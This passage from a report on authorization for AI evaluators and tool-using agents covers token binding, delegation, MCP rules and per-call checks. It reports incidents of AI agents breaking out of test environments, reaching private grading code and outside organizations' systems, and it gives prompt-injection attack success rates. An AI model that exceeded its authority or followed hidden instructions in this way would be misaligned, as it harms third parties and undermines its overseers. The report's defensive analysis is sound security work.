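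The viewer could read more than its users were entitled to see, a common weakness in diagnostic features. The stolen key is more like the tokens taken from Okta's support files. Neither incident exposed an AI company's secrets, as far as METR and its security consultants could tell.

Evaluators who work on a company's own equipment need to store fewer secrets on their own systems, so these accidents would matter less. Their accounts at the company would still be worth stealing, and attackers could deceive them as they deceived Twitter's employees.

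### When someone misuses legitimate access

No publicly reported case appears to involve an evaluator deliberately leaking or misusing confidential access to an AI model. The closest case concerns a contractor. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 large technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too useful to hackers for general release. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

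Anthropic confirmed to Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that one member of the group that reportedly gained access worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak to guess where Mythos was. The group had reportedly kept using the model since, though not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, and that Anthropic had no indication that the activity had spread further.

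If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's login let the group reach an unreleased model that it had no permission to use. This is evidence that access for outside workers can expose such a model, but not that access for evaluators has done so. Checking whether each person was entitled to use the model, as METR says it does on its own systems, might have stopped the group.

The lack of known misuse by evaluators is weak evidence that the risk is small, because staff-level access at Anthropic began only in October 2026 and an evaluator could pass on a secret in conversation without leaving any record. METR uses mock questioning to prepare its staff for such conversations. In its rules, METR warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because this helps others work out which models they can access. It also warns them about betting on public prediction markets on subjects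 where they may have inside knowledge.

### When the test environment has too much access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached systems outside the test, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the agents later reached private grading code. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

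The incident is relevant because test environments, like sandboxes in commercial agent tools, have their own privileges. An unintended connection is more dangerous in a test environment than in an ordinary product because evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported three cases in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth and reports that the same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

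The environment's connection worked as ambient authority because it applied to any address the model tried. Nobody had effectively checked that the test was as isolated as the instructions claimed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both explanations are needed because the connection made the break-ins possible but does not explain why the models went ahead with them.

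The UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its test, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. Because the access was deliberate, better isolation would not have been enough to prevent this. Some tests need a real connection, so evaluators have to limit what the model can reach and watch what it does.

### The cost of weaker scrutiny

Giving evaluators less access would reduce the damage from a stolen account or a dishonest evaluator. It would do much less to reduce the risks from test environments, which have caused the most serious publicly known harm. OpenAI ran the July test itself, and Anthropic's partner supplied faulty tests, which doesn't require access to Anthropic's secrets.

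Outside evaluators have also helped companies find security problems. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's agreement, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth one, which the company later found because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

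OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack at its offices for a total of six days. After they noted gaps in their evidence, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more complete transcripts. Evaluators who could only query the released models could not have reconstructed what happened, and Apollo Research argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the problem.

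These investigations still depended on the company's cooperation. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator with secure access but no independent right to it may protect a company's secrets but also soften its criticism of the company.

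The public record is too short to show how much access evaluators should have. A single theft of a leading model's weights could do more harm than all the incidents involving evaluators so far, and a few months of staff-level access without such a theft is weak evidence of how likely one is. But the known failures came from an unprotected personal server, a public page connected to private data, and tests with unintended internet access. Companies and evaluators can fix all of these without blocking access that evaluators need.

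## Ways to tie each action to the right authority

METR's transcript viewer could read more than its visitors were allowed to see, and Facebook's View As feature created tokens that its users should not have had. Developers can remove authority that such a feature doesn't need, make stolen credentials harder to use, or check whose authority applies before each action, but no single remedy would have worked in every case.

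### Previewing another user's view without a token

Facebook's breach was possible because its server generated an access token for the person whose view it was simulating. A preview can instead calculate what that person would see, without acting as them. If Nadia asks how her profile looks to Tom, it could work like this:

1. The server treats Nadia as the logged-in user throughout.
2. For each post and photo on her profile, it asks the privacy rules whether Tom could see it. Tom's name is only an input to the rules.
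3. It displays the items that pass on a page with no forms or buttons.

If a developer left the video uploader on that page by mistake, it would request a token for the current user, who is still Nadia, so she would get a token for her own account. This design would have prevented the theft even with Facebook's first two bugs in place.

The preview has to use the same privacy rules as the live site. If developers write a second copy for the preview, they may later change one copy and forget the other, and Nadia would think her photos are more private than they are.

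This approach suits View As because Nadia is looking at her own profile. An administrator previewing a student's Canvas page would still see the student's grades, so the student would be safe from a leaked token but would gain no privacy. A calculated view also can't show whether an action, such as submitting an assignment, works. A fictional account like Canvas's Test Student is better for that.

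Leila could have used a similar calculation to check her help-desk agent, which ran on her own stored login. After the agent answered a question from Omar, the preview could query the database for tickets that the agent had used but Omar was not allowed to read. These would include the ticket about the disciplinary investigation, but also the one about Omar's own laptop, which Leila did want the agent to use, so she would still have to decide what to share.

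### Removing secrets from traces

After its 2023 breach, Okta advised customers to remove session tokens from HAR files before uploading them, a step that would have protected BeyondTrust. People can miss a token when removing them by hand, so it is safer for the program that records the file to remove them automatically. It can replace each token with a label, such as "token 1", and use the same label wherever that token appears.

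The labels preserve much of what support staff need. If Amira can't stay logged in, the trace might show that her browser received token 2 but kept sending token 1. The engineers can find the fault without knowing either token's value.

A program can remove only the secrets it recognizes. Tokens in a HAR file often appear in predictable places, but the file may also contain a password that someone typed into a message. Memory dumps are harder to clean because much of their content is unlabeled.

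### Making a stolen token less useful

Some secrets will still leak, so it also helps to limit what a thief can do with them. A token can expire quickly, work at only one service, or work only for the program or device that received it. BeyondTrust's stolen token shows how much these limits differ.

| Limit on the token | Would it have stopped the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Expires after an hour | No, because the attacker used it within 30 minutes |
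| Expires after a minute | Probably, unless the file also contained a way to renew it |
| Works at only one service | No, because the attacker used it at Okta, where it belonged |
| Works only on the device that logged in | Yes, unless the attacker also controlled that device |

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) names two existing standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, that bind an access token to its holder. The holder must present the token and prove possession of a private key. The key is not sent with the request, so a recording of the traffic doesn't contain it. These standards are for OAuth tokens, so a browser session like BeyondTrust's would need an equivalent.

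Binding a token to its holder is only as secure as the system that identifies the holder. Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that issued bound tokens and checked each request. The program rejected a stolen token presented from elsewhere, but accepted one when the attacker also presented the victim's identity credential.

Short-lived tokens are easier to introduce, but programs have to renew them more often. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them. It does require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for programs that cannot keep their own credentials secret.

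### Keeping both names on a delegated action

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, gives services a way to record both the user and the party acting for them. Suppose Priya is logged in to the shop's app and asks Sam at the help desk to change her delivery address. The main fields of Sam's token might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Priya | The person Sam is acting for |
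| `act` | Sam | The person acting now |
| `aud` | Address service | Where the token should work |
| `scope` | Change delivery address | What the token permits |
| `exp` | 10:47 | When the token expires |

To get this token, Sam's program sends the authorization server a token representing Priya and another representing Sam. Priya's token may contain a `may_act` field that names someone allowed to act for her, so the server can check that Sam is that person. If the program sends only Priya's token, the server issues an impersonation token with no `act` field, and the address service has no record of Sam.

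With Microsoft's Actor tokens, Exchange itself specified the user it was acting for. Token exchange would have required it to present a token for that user to an authorization server, which could refuse or log the request.

However, the standard lets whoever runs the server decide whether to issue a token with both names and how to establish trust. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. The standard also requires a token representing the user, which is hard to get when Priya phones the shop or when a service runs overnight.

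A token can also record a longer chain. If Sam's program passes the request to a courier's system, the token lists the courier as the current actor and Sam as an earlier one. The address service must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, so it must not reject the request because of someone earlier in the chain. An investigator can still use the list of earlier actors to trace the request back to Sam.

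The record is also inconsistent between systems. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal by an independent author, points out that existing standards provide no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token or to classify the types of actor. An investigator might see that "support-7" acted for Priya but not know whether "support-7" was an employee or an AI agent.

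### What MCP requires

Authorization was optional in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, and the rules in the current guidance are still written for servers that "implement authorization". The July 2026 version sets strict rules for those servers about passing tokens on.

Suppose an agent uses an MCP server to find files in a company's cloud storage. When the program running the agent requests a token, it must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. To reach the storage, the MCP server needs a separate token from the storage service's authorization server. It must not forward the token it received from the agent's program.

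Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. Forwarding a token can bypass limits the MCP server is supposed to apply, such as a cap on the number of requests. The storage service's logs may also show the wrong source for a request. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

A separate rule deals with confused deputies. Some MCP servers connect many client programs to an outside service under a single identity. After a user approves one program, the outside service may store the approval and skip the consent step when another program connects. A malicious program could then use the permission the user gave to a legitimate one. The MCP server must therefore keep its own list of the programs each user has approved, and get the user's consent before connecting a new one. Its consent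 page must name the program, list the access it wants, and show where the token will go.

The July version also discourages the method of registering new programs that makes this attack possible, but servers that still support that method must follow the rule.

None of this would have fixed Leila's agent if it had reached the ticket database through MCP. The database had issued a valid token for Leila's login, and the agent used it at the correct service. MCP's rules control which program can use a token at which service, but not whether the agent should use Leila's access to answer Omar.

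Dantuluri and Sundi rate the July version as vulnerable to confused deputies by default, although it has a section on preventing them. Their rating covers whether hidden instructions can make an agent misuse its authority, whereas MCP's rule covers one program exploiting another's consent. Their ratings also call for some caution, because they work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents, and because two of their tables are inconsistent about MCP's support for changing keys, revoking access and keeping audit records.

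### Checking each tool call

A developer who gives an agent a refund tool has decided that it may make refunds, but someone still has to decide whether it may refund £400 to a particular account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorization. "Capability" here means only that a tool is available, not a capability in Hardy's sense.

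In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public code of three toolkits for building agents. The audit examined whether each toolkit, by default, checks the values in a tool call against a fixed policy before running the call.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the input has the right format | Whether the values are authorized |
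| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are authorized |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a permitted list and within the scope of the payment key | Whether this amount, customer or payment is authorized |

A format check can confirm that an account number is correctly formatted, but not that the account belongs to the right person. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance to stand in for a misled model, so the demonstration tested the toolkit rather than the model.

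Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, so the audit does not show that every product built with these toolkits is vulnerable. It also did not cover Stripe's remote MCP service, which may do more. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen. They tested LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. They add that none of the three is presented as an authorization system.

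The missing check matters more if models often attempt unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a separate test of 27 models, in which hidden instructions presented a harmful action as part of the user's task. The mean rate of attempted unauthorized actions was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

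These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks on real systems. The comparison has no confidence intervals. "Cheaper" means that a model's price suits large volumes of work, not that companies are known to use it for payments. A related experiment compared instructions that seemed relevant to the model's task with cruder ones. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, attempted 57% of the relevant-seeming instructions and none of the crude ones. That experiment used one author's test material, with 46 to 74 comparisons for most models, and each scenario lasted a single turn.

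Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a tool that checks each call before it runs. It refuses any call that uses an unlisted tool, contains a value outside an approved list or makes a payment above a limit. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could learn from ScopeGate's refusals. An earlier version had mistakenly accepted a payment whose amount was not a number.

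The approved values must come from people or systems that the model cannot influence. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, a hidden instruction could make it add an attacker's account and then send the payment there.

Meta's support system needed a similar check on the email addresses supplied in the chat. For some tools, developers don't have to let the model supply the value. Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration medical assistant whose tool could look up any patient by number. Telling the model to discuss only the logged-in patient was not enough, so Quarkslab changed the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session. In Omar's case, a tool that searched only for tickets he had submitted would have found his laptop without exposing his colleague.

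Checking calls individually can still miss harm that builds up. If ScopeGate allows refunds of up to £50, an agent might make a hundred separate refunds of £49. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps, which were limiting such combined effects and enforcing rules while an agent is running.

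### Capability designs for agents

Several newer systems give an agent a narrow permission for each task instead of a login that covers everything. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was an early influence on these systems. David C calls it one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through system design. CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts what the agent can do with it accordingly.

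*AgentCap* combines this kind of tracking with capabilities. When a model proposes a payment, a separate program checks whether the payment fits the declared task and where the recipient's details came from. The program accepts a recipient named in the user's request but rejects one that appears only in a document the agent has read. If the payment passes, the program issues a signed capability that might allow one payment within the next 30 seconds. A second program checks the capability before carrying out the payment.

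*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that pass work to other agents. Each permission specifies who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, and where that data may go. An agent can pass on a narrower permission but never a broader one. If the user cancels the task, every permission derived from it stops working.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without these protections. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are public collections of tasks for testing prompt injection.

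| System and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCap*, GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | Down 7.2 percentage points |
| *AgentCap*, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | Down 3.1 points |
| *AgentCap*, GPT-5.4 on InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | Down 5.9 points |
| *AgentCap*, GPT-4o on InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | Down 11.7 points |
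| DelegateGuard, Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks | 84.4% | 20% | None blocked |

AgentCap's rules sometimes refuse legitimate calls, which causes a measurable loss of utility. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar loss of 8.6 percentage points for its own design on AgentDojo, even when simulated human approval could permit some blocked actions.

The zeros in AgentCap's results come from single runs with rules that its developers wrote for those tools and tasks. They finalized the rules before testing and did not include the wording of any attack, but a company would have to write rules for its own tools and could easily make mistakes. AgentCap's automatic checker found that under one set of customer-service rules, nobody could delete a customer, because the permission to do so required a second permission that the rules forbade combining with it.

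Two comparisons with a rival system, Progent, suggest that the quality of the rules matters a lot. In AgentCap's tests, a model wrote Progent's rules while the system was running, and Progent completed fewer ordinary tasks than AgentCap. *Bounded Agents* gave Progent rules written by people, and found that the two systems completed similar numbers of tasks under attack in two areas and blocked every attack. The experiments used different models, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

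DelegateGuard's results are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs without it and nine (20%) with it, and all 45 ordinary tasks finished. But each task had only one legitimate destination for its data, which made the rules easy to write. In a scripted version of the test, a plain list of permitted destinations also reduced leaks to 20%. In ten other trials, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list blocked none.

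Tran-Truong and colleagues also changed the permissions without changing DelegateGuard. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks succeed. If Leila gave her agent a permission covering every ticket, DelegateGuard would enforce it correctly and still let Omar read about the investigation.

All nine leaks occurred in a code-review task, where the agent's job was to post comments on a public page. Hidden instructions could make it include a confidential vulnerability in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can prevent such a leak:

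1. The system permits an agent to post a certain kind of data to a public page.
2. Its decision depends on the agent, purpose, data label, action and destination, but not on the text itself.
3. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can match on all of those points.
4. The system must therefore permit both or refuse both.

Reading the text before publication can catch the secret, but it can also block legitimate work. In the scripted test, a monitor that blocked every message containing confidential text stopped all the leaks but let only 20% of ordinary tasks finish, because many of those tasks required sending confidential text to someone. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining permissions with a content check where the destination is public.

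### Can an AI agent be a safe deputy?

David C calls language models inherently confusable, unlike ordinary confused deputies, which developers can fix. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Designers of these protections reply that the model does not have to make the security decision. Quarkslab calls the confused deputy an authorization problem rather than an AI problem. Dantuluri and Sundi propose testing a system by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. The system passes their test if the agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it.

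Despite their slogans, the two sides partly agree. David C also recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and he endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Leila's agent read a ticket written by Omar, it could open only the tickets that Omar could open.

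The rule can also make an agent much less useful. If Leila asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the agent has to read text from people across the company. After the first ticket, it might no longer have permission to open the second.

The remaining disagreement is about misuse within the authority an agent needs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of deleting a file. The action may be legitimate if the user asked for it and a violation if the instruction came from a web page, even though the tool call is identical. To distinguish the two, a check must identify which text led the model to act. The paper defines a function that would do this, but acknowledges that a perfect version may not exist in practice. AgentCap's check on where a payment recipient came from is a partial substitute that works only for the values and sources its rules cover.

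The designers are therefore right that a system can limit the harm from a model that can still be confused but, as David C points out, this does not make the model trustworthy with the authority it keeps. Quarkslab's repaired assistant can read only the logged-in patient's record, so misleading it will not reveal another patient's. An assistant that reads email from strangers and replies from its owner's account is much harder to protect, because sending messages to strangers is part of its job.
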